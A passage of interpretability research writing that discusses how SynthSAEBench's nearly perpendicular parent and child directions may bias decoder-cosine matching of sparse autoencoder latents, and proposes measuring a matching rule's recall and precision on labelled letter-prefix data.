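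The choice of synthetic directions could also favour one rule over another. SynthSAEBench gives parents and children nearly perpendicular directions, so decoder cosine can find a child only if the SAE has mixed some of the parent's direction into it. If language models place related concepts closer together, cosine would work better on them than on the benchmark. Repeating the test with children that share part of their parent's direction would show how much the choice affects the comparison.

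A researcher could use Peng and colleagues' labelled data to check a matching rule on real representations. For each of the 756 parent-child pairs, they would take the parent's best detector from a narrow dictionary and the child's from a wide one, discard pairs with a poor detector, and measure recall as the fraction of the remaining pairs that the rule links. Precision is harder to measure because the "a" latent may have real children that no one has labelled. The labels still provide some links that are certainly false, such as one from the "b" latent to an "ab" latent. Each of the 216 two-letter prefixes has 25 wrong first letters, which gives up to 5,400 pairs for measuring how often the rule makes a false link.
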